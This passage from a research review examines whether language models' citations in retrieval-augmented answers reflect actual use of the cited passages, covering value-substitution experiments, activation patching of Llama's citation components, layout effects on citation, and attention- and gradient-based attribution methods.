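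SelfCite's reward could do something similar for text. Chuang and colleagues suggest using it in reinforcement learning, where the model writes new responses during training. If the reward applied to the statements as well as the citations, the claim read from the text would earn 7 and the remembered fact 0.5, so training would favor statements that depend on their citations. Training would also need to reward correct and relevant answers, because an error or an unimportant detail copied from a passage could earn 7 too.

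## Changing a fact in the passages to see where the answer came from

Removal scores are of little use when the model has memorized a fact, because it gives the same words a high probability with or without the passage. Replacing the fact with a false one is more informative, because the passages and the model's memory then support different answers. Abbas, Zia and Windridge ran this test, called value substitution, on six models in *Cited but Unused* (November 2026).

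### One date, changed everywhere

One of the questions asks when the first iPhone was made. The test works like this:

1. Give the model the question and five Wikipedia passages, and record its answer, which contains the year 2007.
2. Check that 2007 also appears in the passages but not in the question.
3. Replace 2007 with a false year, here 1967, in every passage and title.
4. Ask the question again with the edited passages.
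5. See which of the two years the new answer contains.

Qwen2.5-7B now wrote that the iPhone came out on "June 29, 1967 [2][4]". The answer is false, but the year came from the passages, so the claim counts as contextual. If the model had written 2007, the claim would count as parametric, because 2007 no longer appeared in the prompt.

Abbas and colleagues discard answers that contain neither year, which are undetermined, and most answers that contain both. These cases made up 19% to 24% of the total, more than the share of parametric claims for any model. The rates below could therefore be quite inaccurate if most of the discarded answers came from the same source.

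The label applies only to the edited value. When asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the model named Jerry Reed and dated the film to 1977, although the edited passages gave 1952. This counts as a parametric claim, but the actor's name, which answers the question, may have come from the passages.

### How often the old value came back

The main results use 800 ASQA questions and the standard ALCE prompts, with two worked examples. About 70% of the answers contained a number that the program could edit.

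| Model | Parametric claims | 95% interval | Parametric claims with a citation | Contextual claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 94% | 98% |

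Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, probably in part because they have memorized more. The difference is clear between the smallest and largest models but uncertain among the three largest. Llama answered from memory almost twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size, so the model family matters at least as much as size.

The four models above 1.5B added citations to parametric claims about as often as to contextual ones, so readers could tell almost nothing from a citation about where a value came from. The citations on parametric claims could not support the remembered value, because the edit had removed it from every passage.

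The planting test gave higher rates for Command R+ (12% to 57%), but it counts citations that follow misplaced words, not answers from memory.

### How false the new date is

By default, the program moved a year by 18 to 40 years. Abbas and colleagues also tried smaller and larger changes on two models.

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B, parametric | Qwen2.5-14B, parametric |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
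| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is more likely to accept 2004 as the iPhone's date than 1867. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the test partly measures how implausible the new value is, and that rejecting an impossible date is good judgment. They think the smallest change comes closest to testing where the value came from.

Some edits were implausible. The program treated only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and rescaled all others, which is presumably how the founding of the Seljuk Empire moved from 1037 to 1866. The model answered 1037, which counts as answering from memory, but a careful reader would also reject 1866 because the passages are about a medieval dynasty. This and two other flaws in how the program handled numbers had little effect overall. Excluding the affected claims lowers the rate for Qwen2.5-7B only from 8.2% to 8.0%.

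### Answers that repeat the false date and object to it

Qwen2.5-14B often flagged a problem with the edited passages. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the edited year, 2029, but warned that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, the answer included both the true and the false value and an objection to the source. The other five models produced six such answers in total.

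Absurd dates don't fully explain these objections. With changes of only two to five years, the same model still objected in 43 cases.

Abbas and colleagues count these answers as contextual because they contain the value from the passages, even if the model gives a different value as its answer. For example, "The iPhone came out in 2007, although the passages wrongly give 1967" would count as contextual. This choice has a large effect on the model's parametric rate, which is 13.3% if the objecting answers count as contextual and 20.0% if they are excluded. Based on the published counts, the rate would be 47% if they all counted as parametric.

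Human annotators often attributed these answers to memory. Three graduate students each judged the same 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the program's labels, and their majority verdict matched the label in 83% of cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the annotators attributed the answer to memory, while the program attributed it to the passages. In 15 of those 18, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it.

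Abbas and colleagues suspect that the annotators mistook an obviously false answer for the model's own error. That may explain some cases, but an answer that disputes a date in the passages must draw on both the passages and the model's memory, so neither label describes it well.

### Dates left in the titles

In an earlier round of annotation, the annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them because the program had edited the text of the passages but not their titles. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" now gave the year as 2029 in its text, a model could answer 2016 from the title, and the answer would be counted as coming from memory. Abbas and colleagues corrected this and also excluded questions that contained the true value.

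| Model | Dataset | Parametric before correction | Parametric after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |

The early rates were about twice as high as the corrected ones on average, and they had looked consistent across datasets. The corrected figures for ELI5 and QAMPARI are based on only four and three parametric claims, respectively. Some leaks may also remain, because a program that replaces strings can't remove a date that the model could work out from other sentences, such as one giving the phone's age in a later year.

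### Worked examples in the prompt

For Qwen2.5-7B, the parametric rate rose with the number of worked examples in the prompt, from 5.4% with none to 8.2% with two and 12.6% with four. If the examples contain citations, this might suggest that showing a model how to cite makes it rely less on the passages.

The appendix describes the examples as teaching the citation format but doesn't print them. They come with the ALCE prompts, in which Gao and colleagues instruct the model to cite every factual claim, so the examples almost certainly contain citations. But Abbas and colleagues didn't test the same examples without the citations, so the citations may not have caused the rise.

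Their explanation is that a model that cites more readily has more citable claims to get wrong. That could increase the number of parametric claims, but it doesn't explain why their share would grow. The labels also don't depend on whether a claim has a citation.

Another possibility is that ordinary examples, in which the passages are true, give the model no practice in following a passage that contradicts its memory. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023), such examples either had little effect on how closely models followed false passages or made models follow them less, while examples with false passages made models follow them more. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) found that worked examples made Llama-2-70B keep its remembered answer more often on two datasets. In any case, adding examples to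 a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so this result concerns prompting rather than training.

### Looking for memory without editing the passages

Value substitution requires the model to answer every question twice, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether ten methods that need less computation could identify the parametric claims. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random parametric claim is scored as more suspicious than a random contextual one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over the six models for most of the methods.

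| What the method measures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change at the disputed value when all passages are removed | 0.79 |
| Change over the whole sentence when all passages are removed (ConSens) | 0.70 |
| Sufficiency of a passage, as in SelfCite's "hold" | 0.67 |
| Largest change from deleting one passage | 0.61 |
| Necessity of a passage, as in SelfCite's "drop" | 0.59 |
| Whether any passage supports the claim (support checker) | 0.51 |

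The support checker did no better than guessing at separating parametric from contextual claims, and neither did three other small NLI models. On Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 parametric claims cited a passage that still contained the value, compared with 96.5% of the cited contextual claims, so a perfect checker would have separated the two groups almost completely. Instead, the checker gave the parametric claims higher support scores on average (0.33 against 0.21). Abbas and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the claim passes the check. That is true when the passages agree with the model's memory, but it can't explain this result, because the passages cited for the parametric claims didn't contain the value.

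The experiment therefore shows that small NLI models can miss a wrong date in a passage on the right subject. A larger checker or an LLM judge might do better. But on the original passages, no support checker could show whether the model used the date in the passage, because the true date supports the claim either way.

The best method compares the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages. If the model is already confident that the iPhone came out in 2007, adding the passages barely changes the probability, and the claim may have come from memory. Measuring the change over a whole sentence weakens the signal, because only about one token in twelve is part of the date. Probabilities measured only with the passages present were useless on five of the six models, since a model can be as confident in a date it remembers as in one it has just read.

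The 0.79 also depends on knowing which value to check. When the method had to check every number in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### When the model both knows and reads the fact

Deletion scores do poorly partly because many answers are overdetermined, meaning that either the passages or memory would have been enough. Suppose a model has memorized that the iPhone came out in 2007, and only passage 2 mentions the date. Suppose also that the model gives "2007" a probability of 0.99 with that passage and 0.97 without it. The deletion score would be close to zero, which shows that the model could answer without the passage. But when the passage was there, the model may still have copied the year from it, using memory only when the passage was removed.

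In the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B could give the right value without any passages for 220 of its claims. When the passages contained a false value, it gave that value for 191 of those claims (87%). So changing a passage can change an answer even when deleting the passage would leave the answer the same. Even ContextCite, which deletes many combinations of sentences, had an AUROC of only 0.51 on this model.

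The with-and-without comparison has a related weakness, because it mainly detects what the model knows. Known claims did come from memory more often, at 13.2% of 220, compared with 2.9% of the 205 others. But among the known claims alone, the method's AUROC was only 0.65. Abbas and colleagues see distinguishing what a model knows from what it used as the main unsolved problem.

### Why warning readers does not pay

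A system could use these scores to warn readers that a claim may come from memory. Let *p* be the share of warnings that are right, and suppose that missing a parametric claim costs *c* times as much as a false alarm. Then

expected gain per warning = p × c − (1 − p) = p × (1 + c) − 1

so warnings pay only if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). If both errors cost the same, at least half the warnings have to be right. Parametric claims were too rare for that, and the best precision on any model was 0.45.

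Abbas and colleagues agree that a false alarm does less harm than a missed case, because it only makes a reader check a sound citation. For Qwen2.5-14B, warnings had a precision of 0.45, so they would do more good than harm once *c* exceeded about 1.2. This threshold applies only to that model. With *c* set to 3, warnings reduced the total harm from errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, 7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3% for Llama. They did not reduce it for the other three models.

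### Ordinary use or deference under conflict

Value substitution creates a conflict that may not have existed when the model first answered. Four imaginary models that all know the iPhone's date show why this matters:

| How the model works | Original passages | Passages deleted | Passages say 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the date, or remembers it if there is no passage | 2007 | 2007 | 1967 |
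| Remembers the date, but defers to a passage that disagrees | 2007 | 2007 | 1967 |
| Always uses memory | 2007 | 2007 | 2007 |
| Copies the date, but rejects implausible ones | 2007 | 2007 | 2007 |

Changing a fact in the passages can't distinguish the first model from the second, or the third from the fourth, even though only the first and fourth took the original answer from the passages.

The results for different false years show that such errors do occur. The parametric rate for Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 4.6% to 16.3%, depending on which false year the experimenters used. They chose that year after the model had given its original answers, so the choice couldn't affect where those answers came from, and at most one of the rates can be correct for them. The fourth model would produce this pattern, because it rejects more dates as they become less plausible.

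The results also depend on how convincingly the experimenters write the false text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) notes that crude substitutions can look implausible, whereas models in an earlier study followed fluent false evidence 96% of the time.

Models can also behave like the second one. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the real treatment in medical questions and trial reports with something absurd or dangerous, such as a SIM card or heroin. Without the reports, the nine models were more likely to call the effect uncertain. When given the reports, they mostly drew the same conclusions as they had about the real treatments. The questions also named the false treatment, which may have encouraged the models to accept it. Still, a model that follows an edited passage might not have needed the passage if it had matched what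 the model already remembered.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that conflict can change how models answer. It replaces names, dates and numbers in Wikipedia excerpts with invented ones. Accuracy fell as the share replaced rose to about half, but partly recovered when all of them were replaced. Models seem to handle a mixture of familiar and false facts less well than a completely fictitious document, and changing one date produces such a mixture. With completely fictitious documents, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions repeated the real fact. This rate can't be compared directly with those from value substitution, because it covers only wrong answers and the invented names may not have prompted the models to recall the real ones.

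*Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts had little effect on tasks that require little knowledge but made models much worse at tasks that require a lot. The rates for ASQA may therefore not apply to other uses.

Some users, such as a law firm that needs answers to follow an amended statute, care most about whether the model follows a passage that conflicts with what it learned in training. The test is less informative for a reader who wants to know whether a particular answer came from its cited passage.

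### The same test before and after training

No study appears to have applied value substitution to a model before and after training it only to cite. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* made a before-and-after comparison, but it used the planting test and examined training that rewarded correct answers.

In the closest work, *REFACT*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to copy supporting facts into their reasoning, inside numbered evidence tags, before answering. The models first imitated examples from a stronger model, then trained with reinforcement learning. Half the reward was for correct answers, 30% was for copying enough facts for another model to answer the question, and the rest was for following the format and copying only from the labeled supporting facts.

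Jin and colleagues tested the models on ConFiQA, where the context supports a false answer. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B gave the true answer from memory instead.

| Training | One-step questions | Multi-step questions | Several conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| LongAlign (long documents, no citations) | 16.7% | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| LongFaith (reasoning with citations) | 14.2% | 18.1% | 14.8% |
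| CARE (evidence copied into the reasoning) | 12.8% | 18.3% | 13.9% |
| REFACT | 11.6% | 16.2% | 11.5% |

REFACT reduced answers from memory by about a quarter, and the results for Qwen3-8B were similar. LongAlign had little effect, so practice with long documents doesn't seem to explain the reduction. But the methods used different training data, and Jin and colleagues didn't run this test on a version trained without the evidence tags. The rewards for correct answers and useful evidence could account for much of the change. The model also copies the facts before it answers, so the result is weak evidence about citations added after a claim.

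Training can also make a model's answers depend less on the evidence. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, studied on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers and learns to match a larger model's probabilities at each token. The training did not involve citations. They changed one fact in each scientific paper, updated the other mentions of it, and measured how often a model that had answered correctly from the original paper kept its old answer. For Qwen3-4B, training raised this rate from 20.1% to 35.8%, while also raising accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4%. A test of accuracy alone would have shown only the improvement. The rate rose most on questions where the model, before training, already favored the original answer without seeing the paper.

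Showing the larger model which evidence was relevant prevented most of the increase. The rate was 22.8% when the larger model received the IDs of that evidence and 14.8% when it received the exact text. The small model never saw this information, so a training signal based on the right evidence can affect reliance even if the model being trained doesn't cite anything.

Xu and colleagues also trained the small model on pairs of documents that support different answers to the same question. If document A supports answer a, and document B supports answer b, the additional loss is

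max(0, m − s(a | A) + s(b | A)) + max(0, m − s(b | B) + s(a | B))

where *s* is the average log-probability per token of an answer and *m* is a chosen margin. A model that ignores the documents has the same preference between a and b in both cases, so its loss can't fall below 2m. To reach zero, it has to change its preference with the document. Adding this loss and training on both documents lowered the rate of kept answers from 35.8% to 25.9%, which was still above the rate before distillation.

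To isolate the effect of citation training, an experimenter could train two copies of a model on the same questions, passages and answers, but remove the citations from one copy's training examples. Both copies would then answer new questions using passages that had been changed in small, plausible ways. If the copy trained with citations followed the changes more often, learning to cite would have made its answers depend more on the passages, at least when the passages conflict with its memory.

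## How one model decides to cite, seen from inside

Value substitution involves changing a model's input and examining its output. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Ian van Dort and Maria Heuss instead changed the internal computation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to find out which parts of the model make it write a citation after an answer.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

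The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates in 32 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Activation patching takes an activation from one run of the model, inserts it at the same place in another run and measures how the output changes.

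In one example, the prompt contains the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asks for the capital of Uganda. A second prompt asks the same question but replaces the document with a distractor, a sentence of the same form about something else, such as "Lima is the capital of Peru" (an invented example). The instructions tell the model to cite [1] when it uses information from the document, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. After "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model should therefore write "[" for the first prompt and "." for the second.

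Van Dort and Heuss measured this choice with D, the model's logit for "[" minus its logit for ".". A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. The effect of a patch is

score = (D patched − D distractor) / (D relevant − D distractor)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the distractor. If one activation from the relevant run raises D in the distractor run to −2, the score is 2/8, so the patch recovers a quarter of the difference. They also patched single activations from the distractor run into the relevant run to see how much of the citation behavior each could destroy.

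### From a matching name to a bracket

The process they describe begins in the first layer, where an MLP adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document. This information then reaches "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both prompts, yet swapping the activation at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the activation signals that the document mentions the same entity.

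Many heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 then contribute to the decision. Head 8 in layer 15 (L15H8) seems necessary, because replacing its output with its output from the distractor run removed over 60% of the citation behavior. But no single head was sufficient, since inserting one head's output from the relevant run into the distractor run typically recovered only 10% to 30% of the behavior.

One would expect this asymmetry if a citation required several conditions to hold together, as in a logical AND. If it requires both A and B, removing either one prevents the citation, but restoring only A in a run that lacks both does not produce one.

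The signals combine at the end of the answer, where later components such as L24H13 make "[" more likely than ".". The score can't show whether these components make a citation more likely or make ending the sentence less likely.

### Turning citations up and down

Van Dort and Heuss tested whether these components control citing by multiplying the components' outputs by a constant. They used one-fact questions from PopQA and also tried multi-document questions from HotpotQA.

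| Answers | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, citation missing | 1.2 | Over 90% gained a citation |
| PopQA, spurious citation | 0.6 | 9 of 13 lost it |
| HotpotQA, exactly the required documents cited | 1.2 | Rose from 0.1% to 2.4% |
| HotpotQA, required documents cited and answer correct | 1.3 | Rose from 0.06% to 1.8% |

The HotpotQA gains are large in relative terms, but the model still almost never cited the right set of documents. The strict scoring missed some attempts to cite, such as "from Document 1".

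Across all of PopQA, larger outputs from these components produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones, while smaller outputs reduced both. The components therefore seem to control how readily the model cites. None of these tests shows whether the model used the documents named in the new citations.

### Whether citing runs in parallel with answering

The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on its citation. Van Dort and Heuss had expected it to be central to a faithful citation, because such a citation should depend on how the model reached its answer. They conclude that a separate heuristic can produce the citation in parallel with the answer.

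The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The two prompts differ in whether the document is relevant, not in whether the model relies on it. Llama may well have learned in training that Kampala is the capital, so it could have answered from memory even with the relevant document in its prompt. The experiment counts a citation as correct whether the answer came from the document or from memory, so it can't show whether the citation components respond to that difference.

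A matching name is also weak evidence that citing and answering are separate processes. A model that reads the answer from the document has to find the part about Uganda, so the same match could serve both the answer and the citation. The distractors concern other subjects, which may make the match look more important than it is. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would test whether the model checks anything beyond the name.

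The evidence about the answer token is ambiguous too. If the model writes "Kampala" in both runs, whatever part of the activation encodes that word is much the same in both, so swapping it would have little effect even if the citation depended on it. Van Dort and Heuss also report a cluster of effects at the final answer tokens and place the last step of the decision there. That position might matter because signals collect there rather than because of the answer itself, but patching the whole activation can't distinguish these explanations.

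Patching one component at a time can also miss important ones. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions of patching measure different quantities. They differ by an interaction effect, which reflects how much a component's influence depends on the rest of the model. An AND can cause this gap, but so can other interactions, such as backup heads in GPT-2 that have little effect until other heads fail and they take over. The two directions ranked heads almost identically when the paired prompts differed by a single word (a correlation of 0.996), but the correlation fell as low as 0.10 with less similar prompts. The Uganda prompts differ mainly in the names in one sentence, which may keep the gap smaller. But van Dort and Heuss found larger effects in one direction than in the other, so interactions probably matter here too.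 A low score for the answer token is therefore only weak evidence that the token doesn't matter.

On HotpotQA, strengthening the citation components raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which hints at some overlap between citing and answering. But the gain might also come from changes in how the model phrased its answers, since the score depends on whether the right string appears. On PopQA, repairing missed citations barely affected the answers.

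Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they didn't map the components that produce the answer, so they couldn't compare them with those that produce the citation. They also studied only one model, with one document and one fact at a time. A more direct test would keep the document relevant but change it to name Entebbe. If the citation components behaved the same way whether the model answered "Entebbe" or "Kampala", their behavior wouldn't depend on where the answer came from.

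Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, studied the same model in a harder setting, with reports based on up to 15 documents. They recorded its internal activity as it wrote each citation number and had a larger model judge whether the cited document supported the claim. Correct citations came with larger updates from the MLPs, which they associate with parametric memory. They suggest that the model uses this memory to confirm the documents' content. The pattern would also fit a model that cites best when the answer is already in its memory. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it labeled citations only by whether the document supported the claim. The best detector separated correct from incorrect citations only moderately well (AUROC 0.737).

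### The same facts in a different layout

A citation may also depend on how a document is formatted. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, tested this with a search agent based on GPT-5.4, a much larger model than Llama-3.1-8B. They selected 113 pairs of documents from the agent's recorded searches, each pair supporting the same fact. They rewrote one document in each pair both as plain prose and as structured text with headings and either lists or a table. The two versions had to keep the same facts and be similar in length. The agent then wrote its final answer again with each version, while the rest of the search record stayed the same.

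The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84). The other document in the pair lost almost none, and the total number of citations didn't rise. One page, about how long a passport must remain valid, got no citations as prose but three or four as structured text. The effect on whether the agent cited the document at all was inconclusive, at 4.5 percentage points (−1.4 to 10.4).

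Headings and lists may not be the cause, because the two versions also differed in wording. When Selvam and Ghosh put the exact words of the prose version into a list, the chance of a citation rose by 6.7 points across all pairs, but fell by 5 points in a subset they ran twice.

According to an LLM judge, the answers stated the facts shared by the two documents about equally often with either version. So the layout seems to have changed which source got credit more than it changed what the answers said. But the agent may have drawn more on the structured text when it wrote the new answer, in which case the extra citations could be faithful. Selvam and Ghosh say they measured visible credit, not reliance.

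Their other results suggest that simple citation counts can overstate the effect of a document's position. The agent cited 85% of documents that first appeared at the top of the search results and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place. But swapping the positions of two matched documents changed the chance of a citation by 7.9 percentage points, and did not change it in a second set of 56 pairs. Search engines put better pages first, so the preferences for early passages in FullCite and Command R+ may partly reflect the quality of those passages.

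Selvam and Ghosh found that when the agent wrote the answer again with nothing changed, it switched between citing the document and not citing it in 15% of cases. A planting test has to control for this kind of random variation.

### Citations the model doesn't write

If the written marker is unreliable, a program could ignore it and work out the sources from the model's computation. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this with a method called MIRAGE:

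1. For each token in the answer, compare the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the documents. Keep the tokens where they differ most.
2. For each of these, find the token that the model would have preferred without the documents.
3. Compute how sensitive the difference between the two tokens' probabilities is to small changes in each word of the documents (its gradient).
4. Cite the documents that contain the most influential words.

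In one example, the model writes "smaller" where it would have written "PC" without the documents, and the method traces this choice to the word "few" in document 1.

Qi and colleagues had two models answer ELI5 questions with citations, then replaced the citations with those generated by MIRAGE. Citation F1 rose from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr and from 26.0 to 27.6 for LLaMA 2. The models' own citations were a weak baseline because more than half of the sentences had none.

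MIRAGE can flag a citation that the support checker accepts. For example, when asked how a library book sets off an alarm, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited a home security document about how to stop a siren that has already gone off. The support checker accepted the citation, but MIRAGE did not trace the sentence to any document. In another answer, Zephyr wrote that a password can cancel the alarm, and MIRAGE traced that sentence to the same home security document.

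*Reading Citations from Attention* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, describes a simpler method using a single attention head. As the model writes, each head spreads its attention over the earlier text. To choose a head, the researchers matched clauses in sample answers with source sentences of similar meaning, then looked for the head whose attention most often fell on the matching sentence. The model then answers new questions without being told to cite. A program adds up the head's attention to each source sentence and cites the sentences with the most, unless the attention is too spread out.

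The table shows citation F1 on LongBench-Cite, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Citations the model writes | Matching by meaning afterward | Attention of one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 65.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 | 67.5 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | not reported | 86.4 |

LongCite-8B started out as Llama-3.1-8B, so the last two rows help show what citation training changes. The same head scored 2.9 points higher in the trained model. The researchers suggest that the training sharpened the model's attention to relevant text, which would mean it changed how the model reads and not just how it formats its output. However, LongCite also had a different prompt and gave more correct answers, which are probably easier to support.

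The scores may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used 50 examples from the benchmark itself to choose the threshold for citing. The submission's limitations section describes an unrelated project on merging models instead of this method's weaknesses.

In one of their examples, LongCite wrote that a hockey game took place at the Office Depot Center, "which was completed in 1998", and cited a sentence about the arena's location. The head pointed instead to a sentence that places the game at that arena, which the researchers count as a correction. That sentence supports the statement better, but the question asked when the arena was completed, and neither sentence, as printed, gives the year.

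### Attention, support and causation

A high F1 doesn't show that the answer came from the text the head attended to. The researchers chose the head because it attends to sentences that resemble the answer, and a judge then scored whether those sentences support the answer. A model that can produce a date from its training might attend to a sentence with the same date even if its answer doesn't depend on that sentence. To find out, the researchers would have had to remove the sentence and check whether the answer became less likely.

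In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) compared attention with the effect of removing text. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head its own weight. They removed random parts of the text 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, then chose weights that made attention predict how much each removal would lower the probability of the answer. On new examples, AT2 identified influential text about as well as methods that run many removals for each answer. A plain average over all heads did much worse, especially on Phi-3.5-mini. In one football report, the average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word, while AT2 highlighted words related to the answer. Attention can therefore be good evidence of which text influenced an answer, but only after someone has checked it against removals.

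Similarity scores have a different weakness. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several scores could pick out the passages that contained an answer. Scores based on the similarity between question and passage were almost perfect when the other passages came from unrelated questions, but fell to chance when the other passages were about the same question and lacked the answer. A score based on removing each passage performed about equally well in both cases. The researchers knew which passages contained the answer but had no independent record of which ones the model used, so this isn't a complete test of causation either. It does show that easy distractors can make a measure look much better than it is, which is also a concern with the Uganda experiment.

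MIRAGE and AT2 improve on similarity because both use information about how the model's output changes when text is missing. For the same reason, they have the same weakness as deletion scores on facts that the model already knows and also reads in the text.
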